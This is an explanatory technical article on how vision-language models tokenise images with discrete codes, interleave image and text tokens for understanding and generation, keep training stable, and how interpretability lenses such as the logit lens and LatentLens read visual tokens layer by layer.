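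When a number in $h$ crosses zero, one bit flips and the other 63 stay the same. In the usual form of BSQ, where vectors have length 1, this moves the quantised vector by 0.25, while opposite codes are 2 apart. Ordinary indices are numbered arbitrarily, like text tokens, so the difference between two indices doesn't show how far apart their vectors are. In a BSQ model, counting changed bits as well as changed tokens therefore gives a better measure of how much the codes have changed.

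### Training codes to rebuild pixels

What the codes describe depends on the encoder and the training loss. VQ-GAN, the tokeniser behind Chameleon and Emu3, follows the VQ-VAE design but makes the rebuilt images sharper. Its loss adds a perceptual term and an adversarial term to the pixel error and codebook terms. The perceptual term compares the original and rebuilt images using features from a trained vision network. For the adversarial term, a second network learns to tell rebuilt images from real ones, and the tokeniser learns to produce images that this network classifies as real.

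All these terms reward a good copy of the image, but none requires the codes for two dogs' ears in different light to have anything in common, or either code to be related to the word "dog". A language model trained on such codes has to learn these relations from its own training data. In a pilot test by Du, Guo and colleagues using LLaVA-1.5's training set-up, a model given VQ-GAN codes scored 756 on MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about pictures. A model given continuous features from a pretrained encoder scored 1,544, and one given codes from a tokeniser trained to imitate a pretrained encoder's features scored 1,252.

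### Quantising a pretrained encoder

Most recent tokenisers therefore start from an encoder that already relates images to language, but they differ a good deal in what the encoder is then trained to do.

| Tokeniser | Encoder | Quantiser | What training rewards | Input for answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-GAN | Convolutional network | One codebook | Accurate and realistic pixels | Discrete |
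| UniTok | ViTamin-L | Several codebooks | Pixels, match with captions | Discrete |
| VILA-U | SigLIP | Residual, 4 or 16 codes | Pixels, match with captions | Discrete |
| TA-Tok | SigLIP2 | One codebook of 65,536 | Match with SigLIP2's features | Discrete |
| VQRAE | SigLIP2 or InternViT | One codebook of 16,384 | Pixels, staying close to the original features | Continuous |
| ARM | SigLIP2, frozen | FSQ, 65,536 codes | Captions, pixels, match with text and with SigLIP2's features | Discrete |
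| UniAR | SigLIP2 | BSQ, 64 bits | Correct text about images | Discrete |

VILA-U trains its tokeniser on a reconstruction loss and a contrastive loss, weighted equally. The contrastive loss pulls an image's quantised features towards the embedding of its own caption and away from those of other captions. A tokeniser trained from scratch on both losses reached only 5% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet after several epochs. Starting from pretrained weights and freezing the text encoder raised accuracy to 73.3% at 256 pixels and 78.0% at 384.

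Developers disagree about why it is hard to train a tokeniser both to match captions and to rebuild pixels. Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that the goals conflict because the first needs high-level features and the second needs low-level ones. According to the survey *Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026), UniTok's developers also saw interference, but they responded by expanding the codebook's capacity. The *DualToken* comparison partly supports this approach, because a better quantiser improved both goals at once. There still seems to be a trade-off at a fixed capacity. With the same number of codes, VILA-U had an rFID of 1.80, while RQ-VAE, a similar tokeniser without the contrastive loss, had an rFID of 1.30.

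TA-Tok, the tokeniser from Han and colleagues, derives its codebook from a language model's vocabulary. They took 65,536 of the roughly 150,000 token embeddings in Qwen2.5, froze them as the rows of a matrix $E$, and trained one square matrix $W$ to produce the codebook

$$C = EW .$$

A small decoder then predicts the features of a frozen SigLIP2 encoder from the codes. Its loss adds the usual codebook terms to $1 - \cos(y, \hat{y})$, where $y$ is SigLIP2's feature vector and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted one. TA-Tok doesn't reconstruct pixels, so it needs a separate image generator to turn its tokens into a picture.

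Each visual code in TA-Tok comes from a particular text token but need not share its meaning, because $W$ is learned freely and nothing in the loss ties the code derived from "dog" to pictures of dogs. Deriving the codes from text tokens still seems to help the language model. When Han and colleagues initialized the visual token embeddings with the codebook, their combined understanding score was 92.9, compared with 91.1 for random embeddings.

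Du, Guo and colleagues train VQRAE in two stages. They first freeze the encoder and train the codebook and a pixel decoder. Then they train everything together, with an extra loss that keeps the encoder's features close to those of a frozen copy. VQRAE uses its codes only to generate and rebuild images (see the table's last column). For questions about an image, the language model receives the continuous features from before the quantiser, which makes VQRAE a projected-token model for that purpose. In InternVL3, the VQRAE encoder did about as well as the original, scoring 61.6 against 62.7 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions, and 85.1 against 83.4 on MMBench. These scores don't measure how much accuracy is lost by quantising, because the language model received unquantised features.

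ARM has the most elaborate loss. Wang and colleagues keep SigLIP2 frozen and train the layers around the quantiser with

$$L = L_{\text{cap}} + 5L_{\text{pix}} + 5L_{\text{sig}} + L_{\text{feat}} .$$

The caption loss $L_{\text{cap}}$ is low when a frozen language model can write the right caption from the codes, and $L_{\text{pix}}$ is low when a small diffusion model can rebuild the pixels from them. The sigmoid loss $L_{\text{sig}}$ matches the codes to SigLIP2's embedding of the caption, and $L_{\text{feat}}$ matches them to SigLIP2's image features.

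Their ablation shows how much these terms conflict. With only the caption and pixel losses, zero-shot accuracy was 0.2% and PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy in decibels, was 15.2. Adding the sigmoid loss raised accuracy to 79.4% but lowered PSNR to 9.3. That drop of 5.9 decibels means nearly four times the squared error, though Wang and colleagues call it slight. With all four losses, accuracy was 80.2% and PSNR was 19.6. Zero-shot accuracy depends on a match with SigLIP2's text embeddings, which neither the caption loss nor the pixel loss trains for, so the 0.2% is less alarming than it looks.

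UniAR's tokeniser learns without a pixel loss. Peng and colleagues put the quantiser inside an existing vision-language model and train the whole model on text about images, adding an entropy loss that encourages clear-cut bits and even use of the codes. They then freeze the tokeniser and train a separate diffusion decoder to generate images from the bits. The decoder recovers most details, including written text, probably because the tokeniser also quantises features from three earlier encoder layers. In their tests, earlier layers preserved fine detail, while later ones mostly preserved the kind of object.

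### The cost for understanding images

Jiao and colleagues blamed quantisation when their discrete-only Chameleon did poorly on questions about images. The VILA-U experiments suggest that the pixel-reconstruction objective caused much of the problem. Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of their tokeniser on 25 million images, one with only a reconstruction loss and the other with a contrastive loss as well. Both versions started from the same SigLIP weights, used the same quantiser and produced discrete tokens. Adding the contrastive loss raised accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, from 57.7% to 68.0%, and the score on SEED, a multiple-choice test, from 38.7 to 50.4.

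VQRAE gives even more direct evidence that training an encoder to reconstruct pixels can badly damage its usefulness for image understanding. Its question-answering path has no quantiser, so the language model receives the encoder's exact, continuous output. When Du, Guo and colleagues trained the encoder for reconstruction without the loss that preserves its original features, the model scored 609 on MME. With that loss, the score stayed above 1,430.

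Isolating the effect of quantisation requires comparing the same encoder, language model and training data with and without it. Han and colleagues come closest to this by training language models in the same way on different image inputs. On a combined score from four benchmarks, continuous SigLIP2 features scored 95.0, TA-Tok 92.8 and a VQ-VAE trained on pixels 73.9. TA-Tok's gap of 2.2 points from SigLIP2 is about a tenth of the VQ-VAE's, but it isn't purely the effect of quantisation, because TA-Tok starts from SigLIP2 and also adjusts the encoder during training.

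The same experiments suggest that the kind of information tokens preserve matters more for answering questions than the amount. TA-Tok's full 729 tokens hold at most 11,664 bits. When Han and colleagues reduced them to 81 tokens, or at most 1,296 bits, the score fell from 92.9 to 86.6, still 12 points above the score for the pixel codes.

Han and colleagues also built a tokeniser following UniTok's recipe, with both pixel and caption losses, and it did no better than the pixel codes. I'd be cautious about that result, because a competitor's reimplementation may perform worse than the original.

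Comparisons between finished models suggest the same, though these models differ in more ways. VILA, which uses continuous tokens, and VILA-U are both built on LLaMA-2-7B. VILA-U at 384 pixels nearly matched VILA on VQAv2 (79.4% against 79.9%) but was further behind on TextVQA (60.8% against 64.4%), which requires reading text in photographs. QLIP, a tokeniser that quantises CLIP features, nearly matched LLaVA-1.5 on GQA in the same training set-up (61.8% against 62.0%), though it used slightly larger images.

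UniAR's results, however, make it doubtful that quantisation mainly harms the reading of text. Peng and colleagues connected their frozen tokeniser to Llama 3 8B and compared it with ordinary SigLIP2, using 576 patches for each. The scores on SEED were almost the same, 72.8 for UniAR and 73.1 for SigLIP2. On DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, UniAR scored 38.0 and SigLIP2 28.9, and on ChartQA they scored 26.8 and 18.4. Quantising can't have added information, so the gains must come from the additional training of the encoder or from the features of earlier layers. Those changes evidently helped more on these tests than any information lost in the 64-bit codes hurt.

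## Putting image and text tokens into one sequence and generating from it

A language model processes a single sequence, so a vision-language model needs rules for where the image goes, what order its tokens come in, and how to mark its beginning and end. In a projected-token model such as LLaVA, the projected vectors replace image placeholders in the prompt. In a model with discrete visual tokens, the image codes can become extra vocabulary entries, and the model can then generate images as well as take them as input. Meta's Chameleon, released in 2024, is the standard example of this design.

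### Laying out the sequence

Emu3, another model of this kind, has a well-documented layout. According to *Emu3* (2024), the sequence for an image with a caption contains, in order:

1. a marker for the start of the sequence
2. the caption
3. a marker for the start of the image
4. the image's resolution, as plain text
5. a marker for the start of the visual tokens
6. the visual tokens, row by row, with line-break markers
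7. markers for the end of the image and the end of the sequence

The developers moved the caption to the end in part of the training data so that the model would also learn to describe images. A 512-by-512-pixel image becomes a 64-by-64 grid of visual tokens, or 4,096 in total, and a line break for each row adds about 64 more. The first training stage used sequences of 5,120 tokens, so one such image left fewer than 1,000 for everything else, including text.

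The line breaks and the resolution matter because the model's position information has only one dimension. Chameleon and Emu3 both use rotary position embeddings. Before comparing a query at position $i$ with a key at position $j$, the model rotates each pair of their entries by an angle proportional to the position. For one pair, with an angle of $\theta$ per position,

$$(R_{i\theta}\,q)\cdot(R_{j\theta}\,k) = q\cdot R_{(j-i)\theta}\,k ,$$

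so position affects the score only through the distance $j-i$. In the Emu3 picture above, the patch to the right of a given patch is one position away, but the patch directly below it is 65 positions away. At a different image width, that second distance changes. The model therefore has to learn from the markers and the stated size which tokens are vertical neighbours. UniAR and ARM, the two recent models whose tokenisers appeared above, also receive the grid's height and width before they generate an image.

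### From a code to a vector

A discrete visual token can enter the residual stream in two ways. In Chameleon and Emu3, its index selects a row of an enlarged embedding matrix $E$, just as a word's index does:

$$x_i^{0} = E[k_i + o],$$

where $k_i$ is the code at position $i$ and the offset $o$ skips the entries that belong to text. Emu3's vocabulary has 184,622 entries. Its codebook accounts for 32,768 of them, and with vectors of 4,096 numbers their rows hold about 134 million weights.

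The language model learns these rows separately from the codebook and never receives the codebook vectors. Two codes that the image decoder renders almost identically can therefore have quite different rows, unless training makes the rows similar.

The other way is to project the codebook vector itself:

$$x_i^{0} = \mathrm{proj}(e_{k_i}).$$

When codes are projected into the language model's input space, similar codes usually start out with similar vectors. UniAR projects its 64-bit codes, which are far too numerous for a table, and Peng and colleagues merge each 2 × 2 block into one input vector. Projection also needs fewer weights. Emu3.5, the successor to Emu3, has codebook entries of 256 numbers and language model vectors of 5,120. A single projection matrix would need 1.3 million weights, while the table of 131,072 image rows holds 671 million.

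If altering an image changes one of its codes, a projection keeps some relation between how far the codebook vector moves and how far the language model's input moves, but a lookup table may not.

Developers can also add image tokens to the vocabulary of a trained text model. Irmiger, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.2-3B in *Learning Vision-Language Alignment in Unified LLMs with 24 Text Tokens per Image*. They kept the weights for existing tokens and added weights for the new ones to the embedding matrix and the output layer. Further training then changed the text weights, and scores on language benchmarks fell sharply before levelling off, even though 10–20% of the tokens in each batch were still text. A higher share of text preserved more language ability but required more training compute.

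### Chameleon's shared vocabulary

Lee, Golden and colleagues (2024) explain in *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* that Chameleon's transformer largely follows Llama 2. Meta trained the model from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. Chameleon's image tokeniser, which the survey *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (2025) identifies as VQ-IMG, turns each picture into 1,024 codes.

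Words and image codes share one output layer. At every step, the model scores both, and a single softmax turns all the scores into probabilities. The model can therefore, in principle, switch from text to image at any point by generating the marker that starts an image.

Meta released the public version of Chameleon without working image generation. *ANOLE* (Chern, Su and colleagues, 2024) restored it by training only the output weights for image codes, fewer than 40 million parameters, on 5,859 images. Training took about 30 minutes on eight GPUs. Since such a small change restored the ability, the frozen layers must already have computed most of what image generation needs. Chern and colleagues judged the results only from examples, so the quality of the restored ability is uncertain.

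Their parameter count also gives a rough check on the size of the codebook. If each code has 4,096 output weights, as each token does in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 40 million parameters cover at most 9,765 codes. Codebook sizes are usually powers of two, so the likely size would be 8,192.

### Keeping training stable

Models that share all their weights between images and text can become unstable during training. The usual explanation is that training can give either kind of token more influence by enlarging its activations. If the activations for both kinds keep growing this way, low-precision arithmetic eventually can't represent them well, and the loss diverges.

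Softmax doesn't prevent this growth, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. One remedy is an extra penalty called the z-loss. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), whose developers adopted it from Chameleon among others, gives it as

$$L_z = 10^{-4}\,(\log Z)^2, \qquad Z = \sum_v e^{s_v},$$

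where $s_v$ is the score for vocabulary entry $v$. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, $\log Z$ is 2.41 and the penalty is about 0.0006. For 102, 101 and 100, $\log Z$ is 102.41 and the penalty is about 1.05. OLMo 2 is a text model, so scores can evidently grow too large without any images.

The z-loss acts only on the final softmax. Inside the attention heads, large scores can push nearly all the weight onto one position, which *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) connects with diverging loss. The fix there is query-key normalisation, which rescales the query and the key before the model takes their dot product:

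$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{LN}(q_i)\cdot \mathrm{LN}(k_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

Here LN is layer normalisation and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. If we ignore any learned scale, a normalised vector has length at most $\sqrt{d_k}$, so the score can't exceed $\sqrt{d_k}$, or about 11.3 for keys with 128 entries. Making a query or key longer before normalisation therefore doesn't increase the score. *Emu3.5* (2025) reports that its model uses this normalisation too.

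### Which positions count in the loss

With $s_t$ for the token at position $t$, whether it is a word or an image code, the training loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t} w_t \log p(s_t \mid s_{<t}),$$

where the weight $w_t$ determines how much each position counts. LLaVA's projected tokens have no index to predict, so their weight is zero. For discrete tokens, developers can choose, and they often change the choice between training stages.

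| Model and training stage | Loss on image positions | Loss on text positions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral | No | Yes |
| Chameleon, Janus, VILA-U | Yes | Yes |
| Emu3, pretraining | Yes, at half weight | Yes |
| Emu3, first stage of training for understanding | No | Yes |
| Emu3, fine-tuning for image quality | Yes | No |
| UniAR, pretraining on image-understanding data | Yes | Yes |
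| UniAR, pretraining on image-generation data | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.2-3B with added image tokens | Yes, at full weight | Yes |

Images can easily dominate the training loss. If a 1,024-token image has a 30-token caption and every position counts equally, 97% of the terms come from the image. Emu3's developers halved the weight of visual tokens for this reason, but a 4,096-token image with the same caption would still carry almost 99% of the weight. Irmiger and colleagues didn't reduce the weight, although their paired data averaged only 24 text tokens per image. Their model could complete partial pictures and write captions, but they measured only its language scores, so it's unclear how well it learned to relate images to text.

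The choice of loss also affects what an analyst should expect to find in the late layers. LLaVA doesn't use the final-layer vector at an image position, because no later layer attends to it and no loss applies to it. Chameleon uses that vector to predict the next image code.

### Predicting codes from continuous features

A model that receives continuous features can still learn to predict image codes if a separate tokeniser supplies the targets. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Semantic Visual Reconstruction Helps VLMs Understand Better*, tested this method, which they call ASVR, on LLaVA-1.5's training set-up with a SigLIP encoder. The language model receives 729 projected tokens per image, as usual. The DualToken tokeniser separately converts the same image into eight codes for each of the 729 positions. A small added network learns to predict those codes from the language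 model's activations, and the total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + L_{\text{vision}},$$

where $L_{\text{vision}}$ is the average next-token loss over the image positions. The model never generates a picture. Its task is also easier than real image generation, because the encoder has already let every patch draw on the rest of the image, so the input at one position may well contain information about the next.

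The type of code made the difference. DualToken can produce codes that capture meaning and codes that capture appearance. Over 14 benchmarks, the model trained only on text averaged 46.8. Predicting appearance codes lowered the average to 45.0. Predicting both kinds raised it to 48.5, and predicting only the codes for meaning raised it to 49.8. (The published average for that last model is 51.3, but its 14 published scores average 49.8, so the gain is 3.0 points and not the 4.5 that the printed averages imply.)

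Wang, Song and colleagues also tried other language models, more data and larger images:

| Set-up | Text loss only | With codes for meaning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 46.8 | 49.8 | 3.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 49.1 | 52.4 | 3.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.1 | 49.4 | 1.3 |
| Vicuna-7B, images of 1,152 pixels a side | 55.0 | 57.1 | 2.1 |
| Vicuna-7B, 2 million examples per training stage | 55.1 | 55.7 | 0.6 |

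The advantage shrank from 3.0 points to 0.6 with the larger training set, and more than half of that 0.6 came from one benchmark, HallusionBench. The paper describes the advantage as consistent across amounts of data, but the method may mostly make up for a lack of data.

The timing of the visual loss also mattered, since applying it only in the second training stage gave an average of 45.7, below that of the model trained without it. The form of the loss seems less important. ROSS, an earlier method that rebuilds visual features by removing noise, averaged 40.6 on five of the benchmarks, compared with 40.8 for ASVR.

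### Answering a question about an image

Suppose a user shows Chameleon the photograph of the red sofa and asks what colour the sofa is. The image tokeniser turns the photograph into 1,024 codes. The software converts these codes to vocabulary indices, places them between the image markers, and adds the question after the markers. The model processes the whole prompt in one pass and then writes the answer one token at a time.

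Later steps take less computation because the software stores the keys and values from earlier positions. Each step computes only one new position, which attends to everything stored. The image codes don't change while the model generates the answer, and the model does not use the image decoder.

Lee, Golden and colleagues timed Chameleon on an A100 GPU, before applying any of their optimisations, with five samples for each task.

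| Task | Average input tokens | Output tokens | Decoding steps | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question about an image | 1,040 | 10 | 10 | 1.3 s |
| Captioning an image | 1,030 | 30 | 30 | 2.9 s |
| Producing an image from text | 14 | About 1,025 | 1,024 | 159.7 s |

### Producing an image

Chameleon generates a picture of a red sofa from a short text prompt by producing 1,024 image codes one after another. It chooses each code based on the prompt and any codes already generated. The tokeniser's decoder then turns the complete list into pixels. Generating the image took 55 times as long as generating the caption, mostly because it needed 34 times as many steps.

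Each step was also slower, because Chameleon runs twice per step when it generates images, once with the prompt and once without. It then favours codes that the prompt makes more likely. In the usual version of this technique, classifier-free guidance, the combined score for a code is

$$s = s_{\text{without}} + g\,(s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{without}}),$$

where $g$ sets the strength. ARM uses 1.5. If a code scores 2 with the prompt and 1 without it, its combined score is then 2.5.

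*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that errors can build up over a long output because each prediction depends on tokens the model has already generated. During training, by contrast, the earlier tokens are always correct. Peng and colleagues try to close this gap in UniAR by flipping random bits in the earlier image codes during training while keeping the correct codes as targets. They report that this makes image generation much more stable.

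Many newer models use a diffusion model as the decoder that turns the codes into pixels. Emu3.5 offers a diffusion decoder as an option that doubles the resolution and sharpens text and faces. UniAR's decoder can produce a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image from only 256 predicted positions. Neither UniAR's nor ARM's diffusion decoder receives the prompt, so the content has to come from the codes. But a diffusion decoder may well add fine detail that isn't in the codes, so the finished picture doesn't reliably show what they contain.

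UniAR uses the same codes to read images and to generate them, so it can answer questions about a picture it has just made without encoding it again. Models with separate paths for reading and producing images, such as Janus, have to re-encode the picture first.

### What the causal mask rules out

The causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, so a question that comes after the image cannot affect the image activations in any layer.

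If the mask is causal and the image comes before all the text, an analyst can record the image activations once per photograph and reuse them for every question. If two questions about the same photograph give different image activations, beyond small rounding differences, then either the mask isn't causal or some of the text comes before the image. Under the same conditions, an adversarial image has the same effect on the image positions whatever the user asks, and the question can only change how later positions use those activations.

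If the question comes before the image, or the model generates an image from a prompt, the image activations can depend on the text. Experiments with the same model and image can therefore give different results depending on whether the text or the image comes first.

Not every model keeps this mask throughout. Emu3.5 was trained with ordinary next-token prediction, then briefly adapted to predict all the visual tokens of an image in parallel. In this mode, it still generates text one token at a time, but each part of an image can draw on every other part, including those below and to the right. The Emu3.5 paper reports that this makes image generation about 20 times faster with no loss of quality. Letting image positions attend to one another doesn't make them depend on a later question unless the mask also lets them attend to that question.

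### Recent unified models

Emu3.5 scales up Chameleon's basic design, which uses one vocabulary and one next-token loss for both text and images. It has 34.1 billion parameters and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, mainly from video frames and transcripts. Image codes make up 46% of its 282,926 vocabulary entries.

Emu3.5's tokeniser needs only a quarter as many tokens per image as Emu3's, and its developers say it reconstructs images better. But when Irmiger and colleagues compared image tokenisers on photographs, medical images, printed text and handwriting, Emu3.5's reconstructions were clearly less accurate than Emu3's. Its tokeniser averaged 2,726 tokens per image and a PSNR of 23.9, against 10,947 tokens and 29.6 for Emu3's, which means nearly four times the squared pixel error. Irmiger and colleagues chose Emu3's tokeniser for their own model.

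ARM and UniAR, both from 2026, keep images and text more separate than Chameleon does. Both start from a text-only language model and add a separate output layer for visual tokens. Peng and colleagues also gave UniAR four extra transformer layers used only for image generation, to reduce interference between generating images and understanding them. With separate output layers, words and image codes no longer share one softmax. This may remove one source of instability, though neither team tested it directly.

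These models still understand images less well than models that don't generate them, but the gap has narrowed. Wang and colleagues report that ARM scores 40.2 on MMMU, which matches or beats some unified models that use continuous features, such as Janus-Pro. InternVL3, which doesn't generate images, scored 62.7 in the VQRAE experiments, although differences in size and training data probably explain part of that lead.

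## Reading what visual tokens represent, layer by layer

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 576 image positions, each with one vector at the input and another after each of the 32 layers, for a total of about 19,000 vectors per photograph. Each vector contains 4,096 numbers, and one way to interpret it is to find the words it most resembles. Researchers call these methods lenses, and three of them need no training.

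### Three lenses

The simplest lens finds the nearest word embedding. With $x_i^l$ for the vector at image position $i$ in layer $l$, and $E_v$ for the embedding of vocabulary entry $v$, it picks

$$\hat v = \arg\max_v \cos(x_i^l, E_v), \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, call this EmbedLens and keep the five best matches.

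The logit lens applies the model's output step early. With $U_v$ for the column of the output vocabulary matrix that belongs to $v$, it computes

$$p(v \mid x_i^l) = \frac{e^{x_i^l \cdot U_v}}{\sum_w e^{x_i^l \cdot U_w}}.$$

It uses a dot product, so both the length and the direction of a word's vector matter. If $x$ is (1, 0.2), a word at (1, 0) has the higher cosine similarity (0.98 versus 0.83), but a word at (2, 2) has the higher dot product (2.4 versus 1).

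LatentLens, from Krojer and colleagues, uses words in context. It first runs a large set of sentences through the same language model and stores the activations. With $r_{j,t}^{m}$ for the activation of token $t$ of sentence $j$ in layer $m$, it picks

$$(\hat j, \hat t, \hat m) = \arg\max_{j,t,m} \cos(x_i^l, r_{j,t}^{m}).$$

The result is a word in its sentence, such as "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". The layers $l$ and $m$ can differ.

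| Lens | Compares the visual token with | Assumes | Tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest word embedding | Words before the first layer | The token resembles a word without context | When the content has no single word, or resembles words only in context |
| Logit lens | The output weights for each word | The layer already represents content the way the output layer does | In early layers, or when the vector points to the next word instead of the current one |
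| LatentLens | Words inside sentences, in several layers | The sentences cover what the image shows | On images unlike anything in the sentences, such as scientific ones |

The next-word problem is clear in pictures of printed text. At one patch, LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato", the next word in "couch potato". All three lenses return a best match even when nothing matches well, so someone has to check whether the words fit the patch.

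### Words in LLaVA's late layers

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) reported an early result on LLaVA-1.5 in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. They applied the logit lens to the patches of a large object in each of 170 photographs. In the best layer for each photograph, the top word was the object's name at 23.7% of those patches. The best layer was, on average, layer 25.7 of 33.

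Choosing the best layer separately for each photograph raises this figure, but requiring the exact name lowers it. Given a photograph of a patterned sweater, for example, the lens returned "swe", "diam" and "cross", which describe the garment and its pattern quite well. Qwen2-VL-2B scored much lower, at 6.5%.

It's surprising that this works, because LLaVA's training applies no loss at image positions. *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference* (2024) reports a similar rise with a different measure. The share of caption words that the logit lens recovered from visual tokens rose from 0.1 to 0.39 between layers 10 and 32, then fell.

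### Whether the model uses what a lens finds

Neo and colleagues also tested which visual tokens LLaVA needs to identify an object. They replaced chosen tokens at the language model's input with an average visual token, computed from 50,000 other images:

$$p_i' = \begin{cases} \bar p & \text{if } i \in S \\ p_i & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $S$ is the set of positions to remove. An average vector is a better replacement than zeros because it keeps roughly the length that the model expects. They used small objects, and only photographs in which LLaVA no longer named the object once noise covered it, so the model couldn't simply guess from the scene.

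The table gives the share of initially correct identifications that LLaVA-1.5 lost.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Describing the image | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own patches | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| The same plus adjacent patches | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| The same plus two rings of patches | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Tokens that a gradient method rated most important | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
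| Random tokens | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of over 70%, therefore occurs only when the neighbouring patches are removed too. This makes sense because the encoder spreads some information about the object to the patches around it. The sample also seems small. The first four figures in each of the two middle columns are rounded multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 photographs, although the full filtered set had 4,318. The effect still looks reliable, because a second model, LLaVA-Phi, lost 83% of its descriptions when the adjacent patches were also removed.

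The experiment shows that information at the object's patches matters, but not that the model uses the word-like form the vectors take around layer 26. The replacement happens at the input, so it affects every later layer.

A lens can also show words that don't affect the answer. For a photograph of apples, the logit lens returned number words at background patches. When Neo and colleagues replaced the tokens at those patches, LLaVA's description stayed the same, and the number words still appeared. They suspect that the language model itself produces such words.

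A model can also answer correctly about an object when the answer can't be read from the object's own token. Fan and colleagues showed LLaVA-1.5 a picture with a green "9" small enough to fit in one patch. Using EmbedLens, they found "nine" and "number" in that patch's token but no word for green in any layer, yet the model correctly answered "green". The answer was still "green" when they recoloured the digit blue, and it changed only when they recoloured the surroundings. A correct answer about an object can thus depend on tokens outside it.

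### LatentLens on 15 models

Krojer and colleagues built nine of their 15 models themselves. They paired each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B) with each of three encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2), and trained only the projector, on about 96,000 examples. DINOv2 is a useful control because it learned from images without captions. The other six were existing models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

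Their sentences were 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a dataset of annotated photographs. They stored activations from eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary entry in each layer. This took about 13 hours and 26 GB per language model, but a random 1% of the stored activations worked nearly as well as the full set.

GPT-5 then judged 100 random patches per model and layer. For each patch, it received the photograph with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the five best words from one lens. It counted the token as interpretable if at least one word fitted. Averaged over all models and layers, 68% of tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the nearest word embedding and 24% with the logit lens.

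The older lenses' results depended heavily on the model and layer. The nearest-embedding lens made 34–62% of tokens interpretable in the OLMo models but less than 20% in the Qwen2 models. The logit lens made less than 25% interpretable in the early layers of all nine models and 60–80% in OLMo's late layers. LatentLens made 60–85% interpretable at every layer in nearly all of the nine models, including those with DINOv2.

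Results varied more among the existing models. LatentLens averaged 86% on Molmo-7B-D, 55–62% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and only 33–35% on LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. So the paper's claim that most visual tokens are interpretable in every model doesn't hold for the last two, at least with this set of sentences.

The tuned lens adds a small learned adjustment to the logit lens at each layer, trained so that its predictions match the model's final output. On OLMo with CLIP, it made only 25% of visual tokens interpretable, compared with 34% for the plain logit lens and 72% for LatentLens. The final output may be a poor target, since nothing in training made it meaningful at image positions.

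Krojer and colleagues varied the training of the OLMo and CLIP pair to see what the result depends on:

| Change | Interpretable tokens | Top five words shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| One matrix as the projector | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Language model trained too | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| Training only on whether an object is at the top or bottom | 38.1% | 0.0 |

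A single-matrix projector does as well as a three-layer network, so the encoder's features need only a linear map to resemble text activations. But a new random seed changes half the top words, so no single word can be taken as the token's meaning.

### What the automated judge may overstate

Krojer and colleagues checked the judge against their own annotations of 1,020 cases. The two agreed 84.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

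$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Their kappa of 0.68 implies a $p_e$ of about 0.51. That is substantial agreement, but the judge still differed from the annotators in nearly one case in six, and the annotators were the people who had developed the method.

The standard is also generous, because one fitting word out of five is enough, and that word may name something elsewhere in the picture or an idea related to the scene. About 65–75% of the fitting words named something visible in the patch. If tokens divide the same way, about half of all visual tokens, rather than 68%, have a word for something visible in the patch.

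The judge was lenient enough to call 38% of tokens interpretable in the model trained only on top and bottom, even though their matches were mostly the same few generic words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". But it rejected most tokens from OLMo with CLIP after only 100 training steps, when the projector had learned very little, and called just 12% interpretable.

The comparison may also favour LatentLens somewhat. Its words come from descriptions of photographs, so most of them name visible things, while the other lenses search a vocabulary full of word fragments and punctuation. Krojer and colleagues also merged the fragments in LatentLens matches into whole words before showing them to the judge, which isn't possible with the other lenses. These advantages probably don't explain the gap between 68% and 32%, but they make its exact size uncertain.

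A stricter test gives much lower numbers. Using photographs with labelled objects, Fan and colleagues counted how many tokens inside an object's box had its exact label among their five nearest word embeddings. About 2% did at the input, rising to about 10% after layer 7. The true share of meaningful tokens is presumably well above 10%, since a patch of a dog's ear may reasonably match "ear" or "fur" instead of "dog".

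### Why early visual tokens resemble middle-layer text

LatentLens also shows which layer's text activations a visual token resembles most. In OLMo with SigLIP, most of the best matches for visual tokens at the input came from layer 8. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, the best matches came from layer 16, whatever the visual token's layer. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap, and they also found it in all six existing models. The stored text activations start at layer 1, so visual tokens could not match plain word embeddings. They could match layers 1, 2 and 4, but those layers usually did not give the best match.

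The likely reason is that a visual token already contains context from the encoder when it reaches the language model. A word's embedding is the same in every sentence, and the language model needs several layers to add context to it.

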